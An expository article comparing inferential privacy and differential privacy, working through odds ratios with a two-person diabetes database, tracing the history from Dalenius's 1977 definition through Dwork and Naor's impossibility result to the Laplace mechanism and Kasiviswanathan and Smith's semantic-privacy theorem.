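# Inferential privacy and differential privacy: bounding what a signal reveals about every pair of states, or only about neighbouring pairs

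## Signals, beliefs and the two conditions

Inferential privacy and differential privacy limit how much an observer can learn from a randomized release of information, such as a statistic with added noise or a survey answer that the respondent falsifies depending on a coin toss. Both cap the factor by which the release can shift the observer's relative belief in two possible states of the world. Inferential privacy caps that factor for every pair of states, while differential privacy caps it only for neighbouring pairs, usually two databases that differ in one person's record.

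Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced differential privacy in 2006, and it has since become the standard privacy condition in computer science. *Privacy Structure and Blackwell Frontier* (Xu and Zhao, 2025) lists Google, Microsoft and the US Census Bureau among the institutions that have adopted it. Inferential privacy is an older idea, but the meaning of the term is less settled.

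### A database of two people

A database of two people is enough to show the difference between the two conditions. It holds one bit each for Ruth and Omar, 1 for diabetes and 0 for no diabetes. With Ruth's bit first, the database is in one of four *states*, 00, 01, 10 or 11. An observer, such as an insurer, does not know which.

The observer starts with a *prior*, a probability for each state. Suppose the observer knows only that one adult in ten has diabetes, and treats Ruth's and Omar's health as independent. The prior is then 0.81 for 00, 0.09 each for 01 and 10, and 0.01 for 11.

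A *signal* is a random output whose probabilities depend on the state. Computer scientists call the rule that produces it a *mechanism*. For example, suppose Ruth and Omar each flip a coin in private. On heads, they report their true bit. On tails, they flip again and report 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Each report is therefore right with probability 3/4, and the signal consists of the two reports.

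If both report 1, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a *posterior*, the observer's probabilities after seeing the signal. The posterior probability of each state is its prior probability times the probability of the signal in that state, divided by the sum of the four products.

| State | Prior | Probability of "1, 1" | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.81 | 1/16 | 0.5625 |
| 01 | 0.09 | 3/16 | 0.1875 |
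| 10 | 0.09 | 3/16 | 0.1875 |
| 11 | 0.01 | 9/16 | 0.0625 |

The *odds* of one state against another are the ratio of their probabilities. The odds of 11 against 00 are 1 to 81 before the signal and 1 to 9 after it. The *odds ratio*, posterior odds divided by prior odds, is 9.

### Why the prior cancels

That 9 has nothing to do with one adult in ten. For any state i and signal value s, Bayes' rule reads

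posterior(i) = P(s | i) · prior(i) / P(s),

where P(s) is the overall probability of s, the sum of P(s | k) · prior(k) over all states k. Write the same line for a state j and divide the first by the second. P(s) appears in both and drops out:

posterior(i) / posterior(j) = [P(s | i) / P(s | j)] · [prior(i) / prior(j)].

So the odds ratio of i and j equals P(s | i) / P(s | j), here (9/16)/(1/16) = 9, and does not depend on the prior. Two observers with different priors will end with different posteriors, but the signal multiplies each observer's odds of i against j by the same number.

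A cap on the odds ratio therefore needs to be checked under only one prior, provided that prior has *full support*, meaning it gives every state a positive probability. Xu and Zhao make the same observation. Without full support, the check can miss a violation: if an observer is certain that Omar is healthy, a signal could reveal Omar's bit exactly and still pass every check under that observer's prior, because the states in which he is ill have probability zero.

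The cancellation also explains how a privacy condition can cover an observer with outside knowledge. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) uses the prior to represent everything the observer has learned from newspapers, public records, gossip and so on. A cap on the ratio of the signal's probabilities also caps the change in the odds, whatever the observer already knew. But this applies to the odds between complete states. If the claim is about Ruth alone and Omar's record is still uncertain, the change in the odds also depends on the prior.

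### The two conditions

Fix a number ε ≥ 0, the privacy parameter. A signal satisfies the *all-pairs condition* at ε if, for every value the signal can take and every pair of states,

e^−ε ≤ (posterior odds / prior odds) ≤ e^ε.

A signal satisfies the *neighbouring-pairs condition* at ε if the same inequality holds for every pair of states that differ in one component, usually one person's record. Xu and Zhao call the all-pairs condition ε-inferential privacy, and the neighbouring-pairs condition is ε-differential privacy. At ε = 0, the signal cannot change the odds between the two states in a protected pair. At ε = ln 3, about 1.1, it can at most triple those odds or cut them to a third.

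Computer scientists usually define differential privacy without reference to an observer. In Kasiviswanathan and Smith's version, a mechanism is ε-differentially private if, for all databases x and y that differ in at most one position and every set S of outputs, the probability that x yields an output in S is at most e^ε times the probability that y does. Swapping x and y gives the matching lower bound. The definition uses sets because any single value of a continuous output has probability zero. For a signal with finitely many values, it is enough to bound the probability of each value, since adding these bounds gives the bound for any set.

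The cap is on the ratio of the two probabilities because a small difference between them can still expose someone's record, as a counterexample from Kasiviswanathan and Smith shows. Suppose a mechanism picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's number and record. Changing one record alters the probability of any set of outputs by at most 1/n, which is one in a million for a database of a million people, yet every run publishes someone's record unaltered. A cap on the ratio rules this mechanism out, because the output "person 7 has a 1" has probability 1/n when that is true and zero when it is false, so no finite ε is large enough. Capping the difference below 1/n would make the release useless, because even databases that differ in every record would be hard to tell apart.

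Much applied work loosens the bound on the ratio by adding a small constant δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. In *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy*, Sørensen, Christensen and colleagues (2026) say this is because the strict version greatly reduces accuracy. Both conditions as defined above have δ = 0.

Ruth and Omar's pair of reports satisfies the neighbouring-pairs condition at ln 3, because moving from 10 to 11, or from 00 to 10, changes the probability of any pair of reports by a factor of exactly 3, up or down. It fails the all-pairs condition at ln 3, because the odds of 11 against 00 went up ninefold. Both conditions hold if the signal is instead a clerk's answer to the question "does either of them have diabetes?", where the clerk can see the file and answers truthfully with probability 3/4 and falsely with probability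 1/4. The answer "yes" then has probability 3/4 in the states 01, 10 and 11, and 1/4 in 00, so no pair of states has a ratio above 3.

### The protected pairs as a graph

Xu and Zhao treat the two conditions as one condition on two graphs. Each dot is a state, and a line joins two dots when the condition caps their odds ratio. For Ruth and Omar, the four states are the corners of a square. The neighbouring-pairs condition gives the four sides, and the all-pairs condition adds the two diagonals, 00 to 11 and 01 to 10.

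The gap between the numbers of neighbouring pairs and all pairs widens quickly with more people. Ten people with one bit each have 1,024 possible databases. These form 523,776 pairs, of which 5,120 are neighbours. Alvim, Andrés and colleagues (2011) point out in *On the relation between Differential Privacy and Quantitative Information Flow* that the neighbour graph for bits is a hypercube with one dimension per person.

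For a given graph and a given prior, Xu and Zhao collect the permitted posteriors: those in which, for every joined pair i and j,

posterior(i) / prior(i) ≤ e^ε · posterior(j) / prior(j).

(The paper also prints the prior of i in the second denominator, an error corrected in its next display.) A signal meets the condition when its posterior lies in this set with probability one. Since the prior is fixed, each inequality is linear in the posterior, so the set is flat-sided and convex, meaning that any mixture of two permitted posteriors is also permitted. The most informative permitted signals are built from the set's corners, called the *extreme posteriors*.

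The choice of neighbour relation can change how much the condition protects. Under the *replace-one* relation, two databases of the same size are neighbours if they differ in one person's record. Under the *add-or-remove-one* relation, two databases are neighbours if one has a single extra person. Sørensen and colleagues define the distance between two databases as the length of the shortest path between them in the graph that links neighbours, or infinity if there is no path. Under the replace-one relation no path joins databases of different sizes, so a signal can reveal the exact number of records and still satisfy the condition. Alvim and colleagues connect databases of different sizes by treating "absent" as one more value that a record can take.

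The other choice is the list of states. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011), a doctoral thesis, gives the example of a small company where everybody earns the same salary. Suppose the list contains only databases with that real salary, differing only in who took part. The average is then the same in every state, so the company can publish it with no noise and satisfy differential privacy at ε = 0. But anyone who reads the average learns what every employee earns, including those who stayed out of the survey. Listing databases with every *possible* salary fixes this, because the signal then has to behave similarly across them.

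### From neighbours to distant states

The all-pairs condition implies the neighbouring-pairs condition at the same ε, because it already bounds every neighbouring pair. The converse is false, and Ruth and Omar's reports are a counterexample.

The neighbouring-pairs condition does still limit what a signal reveals about distant states, only more loosely. Suppose states a and b are k steps apart in the graph. Then there is a path a = t₀, t₁, …, t_k = b in which each state is a neighbour of the next, and

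P(s | a) / P(s | b) = [P(s | t₀) / P(s | t₁)] · [P(s | t₁) / P(s | t₂)] · … · [P(s | t_{k−1}) / P(s | t_k)].

Every intermediate term appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so the product reduces to the left-hand side. Each of the k factors is at most e^ε, so the product is at most e^(kε). A signal that satisfies the neighbouring-pairs condition at ε therefore satisfies a bound of kε for states k steps apart. Alvim and colleagues state the same bound in a remark. No smaller bound holds in general, because 00 and 11 are two steps apart and their odds ratio was 9, which is 3 squared.

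Differential privacy allows useful statistics because the bound kε grows with k, the number of records in which two databases differ. At ε = 0.1, a release can change the odds between databases that differ in one record by only about 10 per cent, but for databases that differ in a hundred records it can change them by a factor of up to e^10, around 22,000. A release can therefore distinguish a town with few cases of diabetes from a town with many while revealing very little about Ruth.

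By the same path argument, if no two states are more than k steps apart, a signal that meets the neighbouring-pairs condition at ε/k meets the all-pairs condition at ε. With a thousand people and ε = ln 3, this allows a factor of only about 1.0011 per record, which requires a lot of noise. The argument also converts between definitions of neighbour. Replacing a record means removing one and adding another, so a signal that satisfies the add-or-remove-one version at ε satisfies the replace-one version at 2ε.

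### When the state is a single record

If the database holds only Ruth's record, any two different states differ in exactly one component. Every pair of states is therefore a neighbouring pair, and the two conditions are the same.

This case is called *local differential privacy*. People randomise their own data before anyone else sees it, so they don't have to trust whoever collects it. *Beyond Epsilon* (2026) defines it by requiring that, for every pair of inputs, the ratio of any output's probabilities under the two inputs is at most e^ε. *Prophet Inequalities under Local Differential Privacy* (2026) describes it as ordinary differential privacy for a dataset of size 1 and traces it back to Warner, who proposed randomised answers in 1965 to counter what he called "evasive answer bias" in surveys. The coin-flip rule that Ruth and Omar use is the usual textbook form of Warner's method. Its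 two probabilities are 3/4 and 1/4, so ε = ln 3, as *Distributed Transition System with Tags and Value-wise Metric, for Privacy Analysis* (2025) also calculates.

A differentially private mechanism is also locally private with respect to any one person's record when all the other records are fixed. If only Ruth's record can vary, any two of her possible values give neighbouring databases. *Bayes Security* (2020) states more generally that a mechanism is ε-differentially private exactly when its restriction to each pair of adjacent databases is ε-locally private. Differential privacy therefore protects every pair of Ruth's possible values against an observer who already knows every other record.

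The term "differential privacy" can mislead readers, because some authors count any two distinct values as neighbours when the secret has no natural components. Wang and Tay (2021) do this explicitly in *On the Relationship Between Information-Theoretic Privacy Metrics And Probabilistic Information Privacy*, so what they call differential privacy is the all-pairs condition.

### From odds to probabilities

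Odds are convenient for proofs and awkward for almost everything else. To convert, take an event with prior probability p, so that its odds against its complement are p/(1 − p). If the signal can multiply those odds by at most e^ε, the posterior odds are at most e^ε · p/(1 − p). A probability is its odds divided by one plus its odds, which gives

posterior ≤ p·e^ε / (p·e^ε + 1 − p).

The lower limit has the same form with e^−ε in place of e^ε. For e^ε = 3:

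| Prior | Lowest posterior | Highest posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.029 |
| 0.1 | 0.036 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.964 |

The probability of a rare event can nearly triple and still be small. The largest increase, about 0.27, occurs at a prior near 0.37. With a larger ε, a rare event can become likely; at ε = 5, a prior of 0.01 can rise to 0.60.

Under the all-pairs condition, the formula applies to any event. The probability of the signal given an event is a weighted average of its probabilities in the states that make up the event. If all the P(s | i) lie within a factor e^ε of one another, so do any two averages of them. In a companion paper, *Privacy-Constrained Signals*, Xu and Zhao (2025) therefore define inferential privacy for pairs of events, which also covers secrets with a continuum of values.

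Under the neighbouring-pairs condition, the formula applies only to an event about one person's record when the observer knows all the other records. Sørensen and colleagues prove a case of this in which the observer knows all but one of the participants in a dataset of fixed size and wants to know whether a particular person is the last one. When δ = 0, multiplying their bound on the posterior by the prior gives the formula above. The formula can fail for events that involve several records. For example, "Both Ruth and Omar have diabetes" had a prior of 0.01, and the formula would allow a posterior of at most 0.029, but the actual posterior was 0.0625.

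The odds ratio of a pair differs from the *posterior-to-prior ratio* of one state, which for 11 was 0.0625/0.01 = 6.25, against an odds ratio of 9 with 00. Under the all-pairs condition, P(s) is an average of numbers that are each at least e^−ε · P(s | i), so no state's probability can grow by more than a factor of e^ε, and by the same reasoning none can shrink by more than that factor. Conversely, Wang and Tay note that if every posterior-to-prior ratio lies between e^−ε and e^ε for a given prior, the odds ratios satisfy only a weaker bound of 2ε, since an odds ratio is one such ratio divided by another.

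That loss disappears if the ratio bound holds under *every* prior. *Formal approaches to information hiding* proves that the two bounds are then equivalent at the same ε, as long as all databases are neighbours. The proof puts the prior's whole weight on one state j and uses the posterior-to-prior ratio of another state i, which is 0/0 and so undefined. The argument works if i instead has a small weight that shrinks to zero, with the rest on j. Then P(s) tends to P(s | j), and the ratio tends to P(s | i) / P(s | j).

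### Two senses of "inferential privacy"

Xu and Zhao credit their all-pairs condition to Ghosh and Kleinberg's *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms* (2016). So do Wang, Zheng and colleagues, who in *Inferentially-Private Private Information* (2024) impose it on a secret that is correlated with the data to be released. But Ghosh and Kleinberg's own condition applies to one person's record, given a stated prior over whole databases. A mechanism is inferentially private for that person, with parameter ν, if no output multiplies the odds between any two values of the record by more than e^ν.

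The formula is the same, and what differs is the thing that counts as the state. Per-person inferential privacy is the all-pairs condition for one record after one has averaged over everybody else's, and the averaging weights come from the prior. For Ruth,

P(s | Ruth = 1) = P(s | 10) · P(Omar = 0 | Ruth = 1) + P(s | 11) · P(Omar = 1 | Ruth = 1).

Ruth's own prior odds cancel as before. The observer's beliefs about how Omar's health goes with Ruth's do not.

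With the independent prior above, the probability that both report 1 is 0.225 if Ruth has diabetes and 0.075 if she does not. The ratio is 3, and the observer's probability that Ruth is ill goes from 0.1 to 0.25. This is an instance of a general fact which Ghosh and Kleinberg prove: when records are independent, ε-differential privacy gives each person a per-person bound of the same ε. Now let Ruth and Omar be twins whose bits always agree. The states 01 and 10 have probability zero, the ratio becomes 9, and the same signal takes the observer from 0.1 to 0.5. Ghosh and Kleinberg use a pair of identical twins to make the same point. A guarantee of ε-differential privacy gives each twin only 2ε, because the neighbouring database in which the twins differ cannot exist. (Demand the per-person bound for everyone under every prior, and the result is the all-pairs condition again.)

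Older work also uses "inferential privacy" in a third, looser sense. *Inferential or Differential* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2012) applies the term to a family of privacy models concerned with what an observer can infer about a target record from the other records in a database.

From here on, "inferential privacy" without a qualifier means the all-pairs condition on the whole state. "Per-person inferential privacy" means Ghosh and Kleinberg's notion, which must be stated with a prior.

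## From Dalenius's goal to a promise about neighbours, 1977–2014

### Dalenius's definition of disclosure

In 1977 the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius defined disclosure as a gain in knowledge. A survey's published statistics cause a disclosure if they let someone determine any property of any person, such as income, more accurately than they could without the statistics. The person does not have to be in the survey, and the survey does not have to ask about the property. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure and Disclosure-Avoidance Techniques* (1978), written by a subcommittee on which Dalenius served ex officio, reprints this definition almost word for word.

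In one of the subcommittee's examples of disclosure, a table shows that 36 people in a state receive an average monthly benefit of $190. A reader who knows that the programme pays at most $190 learns that all 36 receive exactly that. If the maximum is $192, the reader learns that nobody receives less than $120, because 35 people at the maximum would leave $120 of the total for the last one. In both cases the reader has to know the maximum from another source, because the table alone does not disclose either fact.

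The subcommittee adopted the definition but advised against forbidding everything it covers. Requiring zero risk would end a large share of official releases, which the subcommittee called "too great a price to pay". Computer scientists later gave the name "Dalenius's goal" to a stricter demand, that access to a statistical database should teach nobody anything about an individual that they could not learn without it. The passage in the 1978 report defines disclosure but does not make this demand.

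Dwork, in *Differential Privacy* (2006), noted that Dalenius's goal closely resembles *semantic security*, which Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined for encryption in 1982. An encryption scheme is semantically secure if seeing the encrypted message tells an eavesdropper nothing more about the original, at least with a feasible amount of computing. Cryptographers have schemes that achieve this, so it was reasonable to hope for the same with databases.

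In the previous section's terms, Dalenius's goal requires the posterior to equal the prior for every fact about every person, whatever the prior. This is the all-pairs condition at ε = 0, and inferential privacy with a positive ε relaxes the goal.

### Bounding the jump for one randomised answer

In 2000 Rakesh Agrawal and Ramakrishnan Srikant revived computer scientists' interest in protecting data with noise, and they measured privacy by the amount of noise. That measure doesn't account for what an observer can infer from the distribution of the data. If everyone adds a random number between −10 and 10 to their age before reporting it, everyone has the same amount of noise, but a person who reports 108 must be at least 98. Such cases are rare, so they barely affect an average over all respondents.

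Evfimievski, Gehrke and Srikant (2003) wanted a guarantee for these cases too. In their setting, each person randomises their own record before handing it over. Their method, "amplification", limits what a randomised record can reveal and does not require knowing how the original data are distributed. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2016), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, identify it with what is now local differential privacy. Amplification at most γ means that no answer is more than γ times as likely under one true value as under another, so γ corresponds to e^ε in differential privacy.

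Such a cap limits how much a belief can change. Raising the probability of a property from 5 per cent to 50 per cent means raising its odds from 1/19 to 1, a factor of 19, so no scheme with γ below 19 allows it, whatever the population looks like. The coin flips that Ruth and Omar used in the previous section have γ = 3.

This compares prior with posterior, as Dalenius's definition does, but it covers only what a person's own answer reveals about them. A collector with 10,000 randomised answers can also estimate how common diabetes is and revise the estimate for Ruth accordingly, even if she never answered.

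### Why no useful release meets the goal

Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proved that no useful release can meet Dalenius's goal. Dwork published the result in 2006, and Dwork and Naor (2010) gave a revised version in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*.

In their example, a person's exact height is sensitive, and a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. An observer hears that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The hint reveals little to someone who does not know how tall Lithuanian women are, but with the database it reveals her exact height, even if she is neither Lithuanian nor in the database.

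A hint like this can be built for almost any statistic and any secret. Suppose each is the answer to a yes-or-no question. An agency is about to announce whether more than 500 people in a town have diabetes, and the observer thinks yes and no equally likely. Ruth lives elsewhere, and the observer gives her a 10 per cent chance of having diabetes. Somebody who knows both answers tells the observer only whether they are the same. Before the announcement, this hint leaves Ruth's probability at 10 per cent, because the town's answer is equally likely to be yes or no, so "the same" is equally likely whether or not Ruth has diabetes. The announcement then lets the observer decode the hint and learn Ruth's answer for certain.

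Dwork and Naor's proof does this for longer secrets and for statistics that are hard to guess without being perfectly random. It has three characters. An *informant* sees the whole database and writes a hint. An *observer* gets the hint and the release. An *outsider* gets only the hint. Dwork and Naor assume three things about the release and the data:

- **It is useful.** The observer can read off it the answers to a list of yes-or-no questions about the data, and could not have guessed them in advance. Write w for the string of answers. The proof measures how hard w is to guess by its *min-entropy*, which is −log₂ of the probability of its likeliest value.
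- **There is something to disclose.** With probability at least 1 − γ the database contains a secret, a string y of ℓ bits, whose disclosure counts as a privacy breach. (This γ is unrelated to the amplification factor.)
- **The release is otherwise safe.** Somebody who sees the release and has no hint produces a breach with probability at most μ, a small number.

The informant then proceeds as follows:

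1. Find a secret y in the database.
2. Compute the answers w.
3. Pick a random seed, and use it to run w through a *randomness extractor*, a function that turns a long and partly predictable string into a shorter one that is almost uniformly random. Call the result r, and let it have ℓ bits, the same length as y.
4. Write down the seed and the string y ⊕ r, which is y with every bit flipped where r has a 1.

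The observer learns w from the release, feeds it and the seed into the same extractor, gets r, and flips the same bits back. This recovers y whenever there is a secret to find, so the observer succeeds with probability at least 1 − γ. The outsider holds y ⊕ r and has no way to compute r. Cryptographers call r a one-time pad: if r is uniformly random, y ⊕ r is too, whatever y is. Here r is only nearly random, and the outsider's chance is at most μ + η + 2^−ℓ, where η is the extractor's error. The gap between the two chances of success is at least

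Δ = 1 − (γ + μ + η + 2^−ℓ).

For the pad to work, w must remain hard to guess even for someone who knows y, since the two may be related. Dwork and Naor therefore require w to have a min-entropy of at least 3ℓ + Υ, where Υ = 2 log₂(1/η) is enough for a standard extractor. If w were too easy to guess given y, someone could guess y at random, with a 2^−ℓ chance of being right, and then guess w, succeeding more often than the min-entropy allows. For a 20-bit secret and η = 0.001, the requirement is about 80 bits, which ten independent counts, each with 256 equally likely values, would supply. With γ = μ = 0.01, the gap is then about 0.98.

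The argument also covers an agency that adds noise to its answers. The informant then doesn't know which noisy answers the observer will see, and an ordinary extractor gives a completely different r if a single bit of its input changes. Dwork and Naor replace it with a *fuzzy extractor*, which yields r together with a public string p, such that anyone who has p and a string close enough to the original can recover r exactly. The informant simulates the noisy release, gets answers w′, and puts p in the hint. The observer's real answers w″ are also near the truth, so they are close enough to w′ to recover r. The string p could itself give something away, but the informant computed it from w′, which is a possible output of the release, and by assumption the release is safe to see. So the outsider gains no more from p than from the release itself, and the gap is the same, provided the noisy answers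 are hard enough to guess even after allowing for the length of p.

The same reasoning gives a lower bound on ε for a release that satisfies the all-pairs condition. The outsider can run the mechanism on an invented database and treat the output as the real release. Under this condition, every output is at most e^ε times as likely with the real database as with the invented one, so the observer succeeds at most e^ε times as often as the outsider. With the numbers above, the observer succeeds with probability at least 0.99 and the outsider with probability at most 0.011, so e^ε is at least 90 and ε is at least about 4.5. A release that is useful in Dwork and Naor's sense therefore cannot satisfy the all-pairs condition at a small ε.

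Dwork and Naor concede that the observer in the proof is "arguably contrived", and they do not want anyone to give up on limiting disclosure. But they argue that the attack can't be dismissed as taking too much computing, because if finding a secret in the database is easy, so are the informant's and the observer's tasks. I think it matters more that this kind of disclosure also happens without an informant. Kasiviswanathan and Smith illustrate this with a clinical study of smoking and lung disease. A health insurer that knew nothing of the connection reads the study and raises premiums for every smoker, including Alice. Its beliefs about her have changed a great deal, and it only needed to know beforehand that she smokes.

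The theorem does not apply to encryption because the recipient has a key that the eavesdropper lacks, so a message can be useful to the recipient and useless to the eavesdropper. With a public statistic, the legitimate reader and the snoop are the same person, so whatever the reader learns can serve as the key to a hint. No such hint works with a well-encrypted message, because the eavesdropper learns nothing from it.

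### Comparing two databases instead of two beliefs

The observer would have learned Terry Gross's height even if the agency had removed her record or never had one. Dwork concluded that a privacy condition should be about the part of the risk that depends on a person's data. Any output, and therefore any consequence of an output, should be nearly as likely whether or not that person is in the database. For example, if an insurer consults the database before deciding whether to cover Terry Gross, the probability of each decision should be nearly the same with or without her record.

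Dalenius compared an observer's beliefs before and after a release, whereas the new condition compares the releases from two neighbouring databases and mentions neither an observer nor beliefs. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, a 2006 conference paper by Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, first stated the condition and called it "ε-indistinguishability". Michael Schroeder suggested the name "differential privacy", which Dwork used in print the same year. Dwork credits the definition to joint work with McSherry and says the impossibility theorem motivated it.

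Goldwasser and Micali had done something similar in cryptography. They proved that semantic security is equivalent to a condition that is much easier to check, that an eavesdropper cannot tell which of two messages a ciphertext encrypts. Earlier work on databases by Dwork, Nissim and others had defined privacy in terms of beliefs and then proved it through indistinguishability. The 2006 paper made indistinguishability the definition.

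The two fields differ in how much leakage they tolerate. An encryption scheme's leakage must shrink faster than any inverse power of the message length. A useful statistic cannot leak so little, because by the path argument from the previous section, changing all n records changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^(εn). With a thousand people and ε = 0.0001, the probabilities of an output under any two databases are within about 10.5 per cent of each other, so the release barely helps to distinguish a town where everyone is ill from one where no one is. A useful release therefore needs an ε at least of the order of 1/n.

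For a participant, the condition has a practical meaning that does not depend on a theory of belief. Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar showed in 2007 that if a person assigns a non-negative value to each possible output, changing that person's record changes the expected value by a factor of at most e^ε. In the insurance case, if Terry Gross would have a 10 per cent chance of being refused without her record in the data, then at ε = 0.1 she has at most an 11.1 per cent chance with it. She could still be refused because of something the insurer learned from the database about people like her. Dwork states that bad disclosures can still happen, and that the person could not have prevented them by staying out.

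### Sensitivity and the Laplace mechanism

No useful release could satisfy Dalenius's goal. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith showed how to satisfy their own definition for any numerical statistic, by adding noise in proportion to the effect that one person can have on it.

The *sensitivity* S(f) of a statistic f is the smallest number such that

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ S(f)

for every pair of neighbouring databases x and x′. It depends on the statistic and the neighbour relation and not on the actual data. The number of people with diabetes has sensitivity 1, since adding, removing or changing one record moves the count by at most 1.

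The noise comes from the *Laplace distribution*, which has a peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. With scale λ its density is

h(y) = (1/2λ) · e^(−|y|/λ),

and its standard deviation is √2 · λ. The *Laplace mechanism* publishes f(x) + Y, where Y is Laplace noise of scale λ = S(f)/ε.

For a count, S(f) = 1 and λ = 1/ε, and the proof of ε-differential privacy takes three lines. To publish the value t, the mechanism has to draw the noise t − f(x) if the database is x, and t − f(x′) if it is x′. The ratio of the two densities is

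h(t − f(x)) / h(t − f(x′)) = e^(ε · (|t − f(x′)| − |t − f(x)|)).

By the triangle inequality, the difference between the two absolute values is at most |f(x) − f(x′)|, which is at most 1. The ratio is therefore at most e^ε for every t. Adding up (strictly, integrating) over all the t in a set S gives the same bound for the probability of S. ∎

For a general statistic, the exponent is ε · |f(x) − f(x′)| / S(f), which is again at most ε.

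The noise does not grow with the number of people, which makes the method attractive for large databases. At ε = 0.1, the noise added to a count has a standard deviation of about 14, whether the town has a thousand inhabitants or a million. Randomised response, Ruth and Omar's coin-flip method, can be set to give the same ε. The natural estimate of the count from n such answers then has a standard deviation of √n · e^(ε/2) / (e^ε − 1), which is about 1,000 for 10,000 people at ε = 0.1. For a town of that size, adding noise to the count is therefore about 70 times as accurate as randomised response, under the same bound on neighbouring databases.

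The definition extends to a list of numbers if one adds up the absolute changes over the whole list. This matters for a table of counts, such as the number of people with each of 100 illnesses, when each person appears under one illness. If one treats the table as 100 separate counts, each with sensitivity 1, it seems to need noise of scale 100/ε in every cell. But adding or removing a person changes one cell by 1 and leaves the other 99 alone. The whole table has sensitivity 1, and noise of scale 1/ε is enough. (Under the replace-one relation the sensitivity is 2, since one cell loses a person and another gains one.)

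Separate releases about the same people weaken their protection. If the noise in two releases is independent, the probability of a given pair of outputs is the product of their separate probabilities, so the ratios multiply and the epsilons add. This is the *composition* property. Two hospitals with some of the same patients can each publish an ε-differentially private table without consulting each other, and the pair of tables is 2ε-differentially private for a patient of both. Dwork and colleagues note that many natural approaches to privacy lack this property.

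Any definition of privacy has to limit the number of accurate answers. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed in 2003 that if an agency will report the number of 1s in any subset of the n records in a database, with noise small compared to n, an observer with unlimited computing power can reconstruct nearly the whole database. To prevent this even when the observer has realistic computing power, the noise in each answer has to be at least of order √n.

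Suppose the Laplace mechanism releases the average height from a database of 10,000 Lithuanian women whose heights all lie within a range of 36 inches. Changing one woman's height moves the average by at most 0.0036 inches, so at ε = 0.1 the mechanism adds noise of scale 0.036 inches. An observer who has the hint about Terry Gross then learns her height, typically to within a few hundredths of an inch. The release is differentially private, but it violates Dalenius's goal almost as badly as the exact average would.

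### An observer who knows every record but one

The 2006 definition is not stated in terms of beliefs, so Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith also worked out what it implies about an observer's beliefs. They considered an *informed* observer, who knows every record except Ruth's and has some prior over hers. They proved that a mechanism is ε-differentially private if and only if, for every such observer and every output, the posterior probability of each value of Ruth's record is within a factor of e^ε of its prior probability.

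The Dwork and colleagues version of 2016 has a short proof. Write x₀ for the records the observer knows and v for a possible value of Ruth's record. By Bayes' rule, for any output s,

posterior(v) / prior(v) = P(s | x₀, v) / Σ_u prior(u) · P(s | x₀, u),

where the sum runs over all values u that her record could have. Each database in the denominator differs from the one in the numerator in Ruth's record only, so the averaging argument from the previous section keeps the ratio between e^−ε and e^ε. The converse uses a prior that puts nearly all its weight on one of two values, the same device that the previous section used to pass from posterior-to-prior ratios to odds ratios.

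Suppose the insurer knows the records of the other 9,999 people, of whom 1,000 have diabetes, and gives Ruth a 10 per cent chance of having it. An exact count for all 10,000 would be 1,000 or 1,001, and would reveal whether Ruth has diabetes. If the count carries Laplace noise at ε = 0.1, the insurer's odds can rise by a factor of at most 1.105, and its probability for Ruth to at most 10.9 per cent.

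An observer who knows less about the other records can learn more about Ruth from the release. Someone who already knows all 9,999 other records has nothing left to learn about the population, but a less informed observer can learn about the population from the release, and through it about Ruth. The proof breaks down for the less informed observer because P(s | v) is then an average over the other records, as in the twins example, and changing v can change the weights in that average as well as Ruth's record.

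The 2006 paper by Dwork and colleagues discusses this using the example of smoking and heart disease. If a database shows that the two are linked, an observer can better predict whether a given smoker will fall ill. Dwork and colleagues hold that this should not count as a violation of privacy. Dalenius's definition counts it as one, and so does the all-pairs condition if the odds change by a factor of more than e^ε.

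### Any observer, with and without one record

A guarantee that covers only informed observers leaves out nearly everyone who reads a statistic. Under Dwork and McSherry's informal interpretation of differential privacy, observers draw the same conclusions whether or not a person's data are in the database, whatever they already know. Kasiviswanathan and Smith turned this interpretation into a theorem, which they first circulated in 2008 and published in a journal in 2014.

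They imagine n + 1 versions of events for a database of n people. In Game 0 the mechanism runs on the real database x. In Game i, for each person i, it runs on x₋ᵢ, which is x with person i's record replaced by a fixed default value. The observer has any prior at all over whole databases, sees an output s, and updates by Bayes' rule in the way that suits the game:

Game 0: posterior₀(x) = P(s | x) · prior(x) / Σ_z P(s | z) · prior(z)

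Game i: posteriorᵢ(x) = P(s | x₋ᵢ) · prior(x) / Σ_z P(s | z₋ᵢ) · prior(z)

In both games the observer forms beliefs about the real database, including person i's real record, and the games differ only in the data given to the mechanism.

Kasiviswanathan and Smith measure the distance between the two posteriors by *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. They call a mechanism ε-*semantically private* if this distance is at most ε for every prior, every output and every person. The theorem has two halves:

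- For every ε > 0, an ε-differentially private mechanism is (e^ε − 1)-semantically private.
- For 0 < ε ≤ 0.45, an (ε/2)-semantically private mechanism is 3ε-differentially private.

The first half follows from comparing the two formulas. The databases x and x₋ᵢ differ in at most one record, so P(s | x) and P(s | x₋ᵢ) are within a factor of e^ε of each other. The odds of any event in Game 0 are therefore within a factor of e^(2ε) of its odds in Game i. This means the event's probabilities in the two games differ by at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is always less than the theorem's constant, e^ε − 1. At ε = 0.1 the odds argument gives a bound of 0.05, compared with the theorem's 0.105. Once ε reaches ln 2, about 0.69, the theorem's constant is at least 1, so its bound is trivial because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The bound from the odds is still only 1/3 at ln 2 and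 1/2 at ln 3.

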